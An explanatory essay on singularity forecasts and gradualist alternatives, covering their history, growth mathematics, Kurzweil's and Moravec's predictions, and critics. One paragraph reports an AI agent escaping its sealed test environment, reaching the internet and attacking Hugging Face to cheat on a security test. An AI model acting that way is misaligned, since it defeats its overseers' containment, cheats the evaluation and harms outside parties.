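# Forecasts of a Technological Singularity and Their Gradualist Alternatives

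## What the two kinds of forecast claim

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine-driven change becomes too fast or too strange for human affairs to continue as before. The idea dates from the 1950s, and for most of its history mainly futurists and science-fiction writers discussed it. In 2026 several leaders of large AI companies announced that the singularity had begun. Gradualists expect AI to change society continuously over decades, with firms, professions, regulators and the public largely setting the pace.

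The two kinds of forecast differ most clearly in what they expect of the next ten years. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. By 2035, he thought, humanity might go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting on space colonisation the next, and some people would probably choose to connect their brains to computers.

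The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, likens AI to electricity and the internet. They expect laboratories to keep producing better systems, but turning those systems into products would take longer, and getting hospitals or banks to reorganise their work around the products would take longer still. The large economic and social effects would therefore arrive over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

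Both camps use the same vocabulary. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. With further training, it can hold a conversation, write software or work through a proof. An AI agent is usually a language model running in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, so it can act, receive the result and choose its next action, sometimes for hours. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, but nobody has settled exactly what qualifies. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had already arrived, while researchers writing at about the same time concluded that it had not (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive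 tasks.

### Where the word comes from

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his late colleague John von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to them to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) points to a forerunner in the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. Adams later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

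In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good introduced a thinking machine, which neither earlier idea had depended on. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would make it "the last invention that man need ever make". This loop, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, is called recursive self-improvement. If it speeds up with each round instead of fading, the result is an intelligence explosion.

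The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge called this prospect a "singularity" in a 1983 magazine article, comparing the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. He wrote that how it would come about could not yet be predicted and was "not important". In a paper for NASA ten years later, he named three mechanisms, according to Fisher and Severini: the steady acceleration of technology, an intelligence explosion, and competition. People would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first, because whoever did so would gain so much. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

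Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the term in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He extrapolated trends in computing to predict human-level AI around 2029 and a singularity around 2045, when he also expected people to merge with their machines. This is transcendence, the expectation that people will leave biological limits behind by merging with machines or being succeeded by them. Adding this idea made "singularity" ambiguous. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that the term now covered both the emergence of superintelligent machines, which many writers treat as a threat to human existence, and the enhancement of human beings, which its advocates hope will end disease and ageing.

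### Three meanings that conflict

The ambiguity goes beyond machines and mergers. Yudkowsky (2007), the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of AI, sorted claims about a singularity into three schools and described a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

The core claim of Kurzweil's school, *accelerating change*, is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong version holds that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and that forecasters can therefore predict fairly precisely when AI will cross a given threshold.

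Vinge argues in his *event horizon* forecast that human brains have produced all technical and social progress so far, and that the future will become different in kind once something smarter takes over that job. In the strong version, nobody can predict what comes next, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do would require matching its intelligence, just as predicting a chess computer's moves would require playing at its level.

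The *intelligence explosion* is the view held by Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that minds that improve minds create a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends the trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction about 2099. This contradicts both the event horizon, which rules out such predictions, and the intelligence explosion, in which progress would depart from the old trend once machines did the research.

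The strong event-horizon claim looks like the weakest of the three. A spectator who cannot foresee a single move of a chess computer can still be confident that it will win. Similarly, someone who knows a superior intelligence's aims can know a fair amount about the outcome without knowing how it will act.

### Why an exponential curve has no singular point

Exponential progress never "goes vertical", though people often describe the singularity as the point where it does. Fisher and Severini describe it this way when they explain the origin of the term, and Adams seems to have reasoned the same way about coal. The mistake matters for judging the claims of 2026.

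Let x be some measure of technological capability, with starting value x₀, and let k be a constant. Suppose growth is proportional to the level already reached:

dx/dt = kx, which gives x(t) = x₀·e^(kt)

The quantity doubles every (ln 2)/k years, forever. It gets very large, but it has a finite value at every date. In every ten-year period, x grows by the same factor, so no date on the curve is special.

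Now suppose that capability also raises the *rate* of growth, so that growth is proportional to the square of the level:

dx/dt = kx²

Dividing by x² and integrating gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, or

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − k·x₀·t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x₀), where x becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, and it has a mathematical singularity at a date one can calculate.

Take x₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 per year, so that both quantities start out growing at 10% a year.

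| Year | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value |

The exponential quantity takes about 69 years to reach 1,000. The hyperbolic one doubles in five years, then in two and a half, then in one and a quarter, and so doubles infinitely many times within ten years. But after two years the curves differ by only about 2%, which noisy data could easily hide, so someone living through the early part of hyperbolic growth would have trouble telling it from exponential growth.

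Squaring x is also a strong assumption. Any power above 1 eventually produces a singular point, but if the power is 1.1 instead of 2 and the other numbers stay the same, that point comes in year 100. Growth can therefore be faster than exponential and still leave generations to adapt.

No physical quantity becomes infinite. Energy, chips or useful discoveries run short first, so the calculated date shows only that the equation must have stopped describing the world by then. Vinge's description of the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded" fits this well. Eden thinks the metaphor came from black holes, where quantities such as density become infinite or lose their meaning.

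This distinction bears on Yudkowsky's schools. If each improvement triggers more than one further improvement but every round takes equally long, growth is only exponential. It reaches a singular point only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for their total length to stay finite. How quickly they could shorten depends on what the loop includes. Forethought researchers who study intelligence explosions distinguish a loop that improves only AI software from larger loops that also include chip design and chip production, where building new factories causes the longest delays. Kurzweil's curve, by contrast, is exponential in Fisher and Severini's summary. Individual technologies level off, but their succession keeps the overall growth rate constant. The year 2045 is then a threshold Kurzweil chose on a smooth curve that has no singular point.

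### The announcements of 2025 and 2026

Altman opened his June 2025 essay by saying that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, said in January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity" and called it a point of no return, according to the news agency LaPresse (2026). In May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Altman went further in a July podcast, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity." In August the founders of the payments company Stripe, Patrick and John Collison, told investors that the singularity had begun on January 1st. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told an International Monetary Fund audience in October that "the singularity is here".

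Nearly all of these forecasts can claim the modest form of accelerating change, and the Collisons claim little else. Their letter (Stripe, 2026) called the singularity a "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term" and said they "simply saw a large inflection in long-run trends", chiefly in the founding of new firms. In Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* (2026), given that spring, a speaker had counted "day 119" of the singularity and admitted to being "a bit tongue in cheek". Kahn (2026) reported in *Welcome to the singularity* that incorporations through Stripe's own service more than doubled and sign-ups rose 50% in a year. These figures cover only Stripe's customers, and the Collisons concede that innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe. Census data in the same article show one-person firms up 20% since 2025 and larger firms roughly flat. That is a real change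 in the economy, but one upward bend isn't enough to tell whether the curve will keep steepening or has made a one-time step.

Clark has the better evidence. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that humans struggle to keep up, and cited mathematics, drug design and laboratory robots. That description already fits mathematics. Kahn reports that OpenAI posted 722 machine-written papers in October 2026, addressing more than 370 outstanding problems, and that mathematicians may need months or years to work through the proofs. Clark did not show that the other sciences have reached this point, and much of his lecture was about what to expect "in the coming years".

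The event horizon claim has less support, although Altman and Musk both borrowed the phrase. People who believed its strong form would stop forecasting, but these speakers still make forecasts. Musk promised an age of abundance. Altman expected robots that do real-world tasks by 2027, and was confident that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. Clark's lecture included economic scenarios. *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), an account of the event by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, gives American output in 2030 as $33.5 trillion without the additional push from AI, $34.1 trillion if AI's effect is modest, and $44.4 trillion if it is extreme. The range is wide, but an economist who can estimate the extreme case has not discarded the old models.

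An intelligence explosion would be the most consequential of the three, but none of the speakers showed that one was under way. Altman in 2025 saw only "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which people use AI tools to do AI research faster. Clark said that AI is "contributing to its own development". According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026), humans still chose the research goals, validated the results and ran the computing infrastructure, though parts of the loop were falling into place. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to speak of "the AI exponential", according to the same article. That is the more careful term, given the mathematics above. It also fits Altman's description of progress that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", because an exponential looks that way from every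 point, whether 1990 or 2060.

Just before Altman's July remark, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped its sealed test environment during an internal security test, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in order to cheat on the test. Some observers saw the incident as a machine slipping out of human control. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, objected that the agent had been pursuing a task that people gave it, and that OpenAI could still shut it down. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, for Jackson, a singularity would also require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. This adds a condition missing from Yudkowsky's three schools, machine agency, which is the capacity of a machine to pursue goals over time by choosing its own actions. The incident shows considerable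 agency in how the agent pursued its task, but doesn't show it choosing its own goals.

Hassabis made the most cautious statement and also the hardest to test. He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that by the singularity he means "the era that we're in". An era has no threshold, so no observation could count against this. Yudkowsky had complained in 2007 about definitions of this sort, which carry no premises or conclusions. Hassabis was more specific in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), where he put AGI four years away or less. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry's forecasts, thought "foothills" was the safer word. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that progress on them is uneven, so there will probably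 be no single moment when the singularity arrives, and certainly none this decade.

### The gradualist alternative

Gradualists need not share Marcus's doubts about what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than it was when they wrote, and say explicitly that they do not expect progress to stop there. They dispute how quickly such advances will change the economy and daily life. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the building of applications and adoption by users, each of which has its own speed limits. After adoption comes diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, including the reorganisation of work that it needs. A laboratory could double the ability of its models every few months while a hospital spent five years deciding how far to trust them with diagnoses. A gradualist can therefore accept every theorem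 that AI proved in 2026 and still expect daily life to change slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates social change, along with the related picture of AI as an agent that shapes its own future. They regard the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. A reader could reject this claim about superintelligence and still accept the rest of their position. It is riskier than the claim about diffusion because it concerns what machines can become and, unlike that claim, depends on what laboratories build next.

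The two camps overlap more than their slogans suggest. Altman wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit", and the Collisons, having announced its arrival, said their first aim was to speed up the spread of AI across the economy. Axios allowed that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change ordinary life, since companies would have to redesign their work and governments would have to acquire expertise. The two sides still disagree about how long that delay can last, and their answers depend partly on two assumptions. The first is whether machines will act as agents in their own right, and so adopt the technology and reorganise the work themselves. The second is how far human resistance can slow or redirect a technology, whether people refuse it, delay it, bargain over it, regulate it or prohibit it. Vinge expected competition to overwhelm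 this resistance, while gradualists expect institutions to keep shaping what happens.

| | Singularity forecasts | Gradualism |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI passes human intelligence and goes on to superintelligence | AI becomes far more capable; Narayanan and Kapoor reject superintelligence as usually conceived |
| Speed | Society changes radically within years, as AI speeds up research, including research on AI | Society changes over decades, even if laboratories move fast |
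| Agency | Machines increasingly act on their own and may design their successors | AI is a tool that people and organisations can and should keep under control |
| Resistance | Competition defeats it, or people adapt too quickly to need it | Institutions and publics set much of the pace and direction |
| Policy | For Altman, make superintelligence follow human wishes, then spread access to it widely | Reduce uncertainty, build resilience to accidents and misuse, avoid drastic intervention |

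## Kurzweil's forecast of human transcendence

Ray Kurzweil has argued for a singularity in unusual detail and has kept to nearly the same dates, 2029 and 2045, for a quarter of a century. He built early machines that read printed text aloud and recognised speech, and later became a researcher at Google. Good and Vinge wrote about machines that surpass people, whereas Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines. He thinks that whatever surpasses present-day humanity will therefore still be human.

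His argument has five premises:

1. Information technologies improve exponentially.
2. When one way of building them reaches its limits, another takes over.
3. Affordable hardware therefore comes to match the human brain.
4. Software with human abilities follows.
5. People merge with the resulting machines.

Each premise depends on the ones above it, but none of the last three follows from those before it, so a reader can accept the list only up to some point.

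### From cheaper computing to human-level machines

Kurzweil explained most of this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). According to the law, each generation of a technology provides better tools for making the next, as when engineers use computers to design faster chips. Success also attracts money, which speeds progress further. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals from the first cells and then kept accelerating.

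He put the law into a small model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount people spend on computing. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows with the total computing available:

V = C₁W and dW/dt = C₂NV

If spending stays constant, W grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending rises exponentially at a rate g, the growth rate of W is proportional to e^(gt), so it rises exponentially too. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. It is faster than exponential growth, but he agrees that it never becomes infinite. In a 2006 response to the writer Kevin Kelly, he explained that by "singularity" he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is hard to see.

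The model assumes that each addition to knowledge helps as much as the last one. Kurzweil considers this conservative, since independent inventions multiply each other's benefits. But if improvements get harder to find, the acceleration weakens and may disappear.

The second premise is that when one method of computing reaches its limits, another will replace it. Any one method follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then levelling off. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that computing per dollar kept improving through five methods: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019, and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. Nanotubes did not take over,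 and designers got much of the later improvement from chips originally designed for computer graphics, which do thousands of simple calculations in parallel. This supports the premise, but it doesn't show that Kurzweil could predict which method would come next.

To compare hardware with the brain, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor, but Kurzweil argued that, because computing power grows exponentially, such errors would delay his forecast only slightly. On his curve, underestimating the brain's capacity a thousandfold delays the forecast by about nine years, and underestimating it a millionfold by 17.

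Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware alone isn't enough. He preferred to get the software by copying the brain's design. Researchers would slice and scan a frozen brain, or later send tiny robots through the capillaries of a living one, then work out what each region computes and reproduce it. He also mentioned that engineers could train large neural networks until computers could read and understand documents on their own, which is much closer to how today's language models came about. He expected a machine that reached human level by either route to surpass people quickly, because machines calculate faster and can copy in seconds a skill that would take a person years to learn.

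### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

The 2029 date is for the Turing test, in which a machine must converse by text well enough that judges can't tell it from a person. Kurzweil first gave the date in 1999. In the 2001 essay, he expected that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain around 2023, and that researchers could map all the brain's connections during the 2020s. The 2029 date leaves a few years for the software to catch up with the hardware.

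In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil extended the same curve to 2045. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, roughly the capacity of all human brains together. He also assumed that the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000. The machines built in one year would then have a billion times the capacity of the human race, which he judged enough to call a singularity. A threshold of a million times would have put the date about ten years earlier, at one doubling a year, and nothing in the calculation shows that society would break with its past at one threshold rather than the other.

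The hardware curve has also been slower than he expected. The 2001 essay fits the twentieth-century data with this formula:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's forecast predicts that the computing a dollar buys would increase by a factor of roughly 220,000 from 2005 to 2023. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) reports an increase by a factor of about 11,200, which is a doubling every sixteen months. In 2001 Kurzweil had put the doubling time at one year and falling. The growth is impressive, but the doubling time did not shorten as he had predicted.

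The doubling time matters a good deal for Kurzweil's 2045 date. Going from one brain per $1,000 to all human brains per $1,000 requires a ten-billionfold improvement. The 2001 essay allowed 26 years for this, from 2023 to 2049, but at sixteen months per doubling it takes 44. An error of a factor of a thousand in the brain estimate would also shift the dates by about 13 years instead of nine. The calculation leaves out better software, which can do more with the same hardware, so machines could still reach Kurzweil's thresholds early. But the case for 2045 would then rest on software progress rather than the smooth curve of hardware prices.

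Kurzweil also tends to place the present at the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth supposedly turns explosive. In 2001 he thought productivity was just beginning its explosive phase. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he thought information technology was beginning to reach the knee, and in 2024 he wrote that society had entered the steep part in the early 2020s. An exponential curve has no such point, and where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph.

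### What transcendence adds

A machine could match every human ability and leave human bodies and brains exactly as they were. Transcendence therefore needs four further technologies.

Kurzweil expects brain interfaces to come first, with people in the 2030s connecting the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. The artificial part of a person's mind would soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 people would have extended their minds "many millions-fold".

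The connection depends on nanotechnology. The 2001 essay describes nanobots, robots no larger than blood cells, that a person could swallow or have injected. Billions of them would settle in the brain's capillaries, communicate by radio, and detect or trigger the firing of nearby neurons. They could replace signals from the senses with those of a virtual world, or link neurons that have no natural connection. Kurzweil expected such devices by about 2030 and thought that size and cost were the only obstacles.

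A further step is uploading, in which a scan would record every neuron, connection and chemical concentration in a brain, and a computer would run the resulting "mind file". Kurzweil acknowledges that this raises a problem of identity. If someone copies his brain while he sleeps, the copy will remember his life and insist that it is Ray Kurzweil, but the original will still exist and won't agree to be destroyed. If surgeons instead replaced his neurons a few at a time with artificial ones, he would feel like the same person throughout, yet the result would be the same as copying him and destroying the original. The body also replaces its own atoms all the time, however, and nobody thinks they have died. He leaves the question open, which matters for the promise of surviving death but not for the forecast of capable machines.

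The last element, radical life extension, is meant to keep people alive until the rest is ready. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, so that a person's remaining life expectancy would grow as they aged.

Kurzweil also uses these technologies to address the question of control, saying that people need not compete with AI because it will become part of them. But by his own figures, the artificial part of a mind would have thousands or millions of times the capacity of the biological part, so it is unclear why the biological part would still be in charge. In 2001 he predicted that superhuman intelligences would act as "transcendent servants" to people who decline the upgrade, and that this would take only a trivial portion of the intelligences' power. He gives no mechanism that would keep them willing to serve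 people so much less powerful than themselves.

### Moravec's successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec had already drawn a starker conclusion in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots to become able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without human help, and then to outcompete biological humanity, which he imagined "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Culture had long been evolving faster than genes, and he was content with this outcome because he thought people could regard intelligent machines as their children and let them inherit the world.

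Moravec estimated the brain's capacity by working out how much computing a robot vision program would need to do the retina's job, then scaling up to the size of the brain. He got about 10¹³ calculations per second. Kurzweil's figure is 2,000 times higher because he counted the activity of the brain's parts rather than the computing needed to do its work. Both methods are reasonable, but neither measures how hard the software will be to write.

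Moravec also described uploading, in which a robot surgeon simulates a brain layer by layer, removing the tissue as it proceeds. But in his account, individuals who upload are joining a succession from humans to machines that would happen without them. His forecast is less demanding than Kurzweil's because it requires capable, self-sustaining robots but no advance in neuroscience. It is also much less comforting, since nothing in it guarantees that people survive. The two forecasts differ less in the longer term if merged minds become almost entirely machine. Kurzweil would still call such minds human because they descend from human civilisation, but Moravec's robots descend from it too.

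### What progress in AI bears on

Recent AI progress mostly supports Kurzweil's 2029 forecast. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute text conversations picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual person. Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor sets a harder standard, with two-hour interviews. Still, the mathematics that machines produced in 2026 is well beyond most human participants in a Turing test, and Kurzweil points out that a machine would have to hide such abilities to pass. Many experts once found the 2029 date absurd, but it now looks reasonable, however accurate his other predictions prove to be.

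The same progress is weak evidence about the merger. Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, first implanted its device in a volunteer in January 2024. The device has 1,024 electrodes, and users with paralysis move a cursor by thinking about moving. The company reported twelve users by September 2025. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man with the motor neuron disease ALS who could no longer speak intelligibly. They recorded from 256 electrodes in his brain and turned his attempted speech into text with about 97% accuracy, at around 32 words a minute. These devices are of great value to the people who need them because they restore abilities lost to illness or injury, but they are a long way from adding new layers to the cortex.

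Progress in recording neurons has also been slow. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from a thousand recording sites to 100 billion neurons would take about 27 doublings, or nearly two centuries. Kurzweil could reply that nanobots are a new method that would break the trend, as transistors did in computing. That's possible, but nobody has built a nanobot that works in a human brain, and he expected them by about 2030.

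Uploading is even further off. In October 2024 a large consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. The human brain has several hundred thousand times as many, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of the chemistry that a mind file would have to include. American life expectancy rose by only about two years between 2000 and 2024.

Very capable AI could speed up all of this by designing electrodes, interpreting scans or proposing drugs. Language models already correct the words decoded by speech implants. But people still have to operate on patients, wait for side effects and run trials over years. If the merger happens by 2045, it will probably be because superhuman AI came first and found ways around these delays. Transcendence would then depend much more on an intelligence explosion than on the law of accelerating returns.

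### Modis on S-curves and milestones

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objects to the first two premises. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that natural growth never stays exponential. Its rate depends both on how much has grown and on how much room is left, which produces the logistic curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Early on, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. When it reaches 13% of the ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher, a gap that Modis thinks most people would notice. In his examples of American oil production, world population and Moore's law, the apparent "knee" came between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. He concludes from this that a technology at its knee can grow by at most a factor of about 14.

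Kurzweil accepts that every method follows an S-curve, but he expects new methods to keep the overall trend exponential and does not expect computation to reach its physical limits this century. Modis answers that a series of small S-curves can form a larger S-curve, which also levels off. He is right that the succession of methods has to end, but he has been much less successful at predicting when. In 2012 he thought transistor counts could grow by at most a factor of eight. Poulson, the new Intel processor on his chart, had about 3 billion transistors, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024, which joins two pieces of silicon, has 208 billion. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population, but by 2024 about two-thirds of the whole world was online. Early data contain almost no information about an S-curve's ceiling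 because the curve still looks exponential, so Modis's method cannot reliably estimate the ceiling from them.

Modis's second objection is stronger and concerns his own data. Kurzweil uses Modis's list of milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet, to show that major changes have been arriving faster and faster. Modis combined 302 events from various timelines into 28 milestones. He assumed that all were equally important and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so milestones that come closer together represent more change by definition.

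Modis admits that the sources were weak. One timeline came without dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and some entries came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class. People also remember recent events better than distant ones (someone once told Modis he should have included Facebook), and this bias could produce the whole pattern.

Even if the list of milestones is accepted, it doesn't lead to 2045. If the gaps between milestones keep shrinking by a constant factor, their total length is finite, and Modis's exponential fit reaches infinite change around 2022. That fit also predicted milestones in about 2009, 2015 and 2018. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis argues that none appeared, whereas his logistic fit puts the next one around 2033. This is weak evidence against Kurzweil, since a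 future historian might well date a milestone to the deep-learning advances of the 2010s. The list is too subjective to support either curve. The economist John Quiggin separately questions how much exponentially cheaper computing adds to the economy.

### Allen's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves focused on software in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, published in *Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, summarizes their argument as follows. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it without understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these likely by 2045.

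Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". As neuroscientists look more closely at the brain, they find more variation and more kinds of structure, so each advance makes the remaining task look bigger. A complete map of the brain would not solve the problem either. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison of such a map to a full diagram of a bird's anatomy, which isn't enough to simulate flight unless one also knows how the parts work together.

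Kurzweil replied within days, complaining that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. He argues that the brain's design can't be as complex as the finished brain. The human genome holds about a billion bytes, much of it repetitive, and Kurzweil estimates that the design of the brain compresses to about 100 million. He concludes that evolution must have built the brain by repeating a limited number of patterns. He also blames "scientist's pessimism", in which experts absorbed in today's difficulties forget that their tools will improve. Critics had predicted that sequencing the human genome would take thousands of years, but it finished slightly ahead of schedule.

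The genome argument limits the length of the brain's genetic instructions, but short instructions can produce something very hard to understand. Understanding the brain also differs from sequencing the genome, which was one well-defined measurement that engineers could automate. Lincoln Cannon (2011) offered a better reply, arguing that scanning and simulation can reproduce a system nobody understands.

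Developers built AI from scratch, training networks only loosely inspired by neurons on huge amounts of text, and they still don't fully understand the result. The complexity brake therefore failed as an argument against human-level machines, because developers didn't have to wait for neuroscience. Kurzweil was also wrong about the route he favoured, though his date may still prove right. Allen and Greaves's objection still mostly holds against the merger and uploading, because extending a particular person's memory requires dealing with that person's actual brain, including everything it has learned, which Kurzweil himself puts at thousands of trillions of bytes.

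### The religious reading

Many critics have called Kurzweil's forecast religion in technical language. *Singularity Schtick*, a Scientific American blog post, described the movement as a "cult" and the singularity as the "rapture of the geeks". The forecast resembles religion in predicting a coming transformation, an escape from death for those who live long enough, and even a kind of resurrection. Kurzweil has kept boxes of his late father's papers in the hope of recreating him. He is open about all of this. In 2001 he called freeing thought from biology "an essential spiritual quest" and wrote that evolution moves towards people's conception of God without ever reaching it.

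He added that this describes where the process leads and plays no part in the prediction. He wrote that the predictions come from trends in technology and from economic competition, and that to stop the process people "would have to repeal capitalism". That defence is fair within limits. The price of computing doesn't depend on why Kurzweil hopes it will fall, and a forecast can resemble a prophecy and still come true. Some believers welcome the resemblance. Cannon, who defended the singularity against Allen, helped found the Mormon Transhumanist Association.

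The charge is more useful as a reason to check particular steps for wishful thinking. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) singles out one such step, the claim that an exponential trend proves the singularity inevitable. A past trend can't prove that. Another is life extension, where Kurzweil had the most to gain personally and his 2001 forecast was badly wrong. His 2029 forecast, which doesn't involve eternal life, has held up much better.

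The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his review *The Singularity Is Far*, shared Kurzweil's hopes but not his optimism that the technology would arrive on schedule. Aaronson agreed that better technology was the only plausible answer to technology's dangers, and thought that people would have to grant rights to machines that asked for them with enough wit and originality. He would have welcomed such machines even if they made humans obsolete.

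## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good expected an intelligence explosion because a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. People who quote his line about the last invention often leave out its ending. The longer version on the reading site Bookmate includes his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

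Good concluded too quickly that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine could design a successor that is only slightly better, and the next improvement could be smaller still or take longer to find. Most of the later debate is about the size and timing of those improvements.

### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that opponents would have to say which step they reject. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The argument then runs:

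1. Before long there will be AI, absent defeaters.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries here, and "soon" means within decades. Someone could accept all of this and still expect AI to change society gradually.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it faster. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, which sets aside the objection that a machine might act intelligently without understanding. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.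 That now looks too cautious, and few people in the current dispute rely on denying this premise.

The second premise requires that AI be produced by a method people can easily improve. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but doesn't meet this requirement. Brain emulation doesn't either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning does, since developers have improved language models for years with more data, more computing power and better training methods, and nothing suggests that this progress would naturally end at human ability.

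The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. There would then be no explosion, even though every machine would still design a better one, as Good said.

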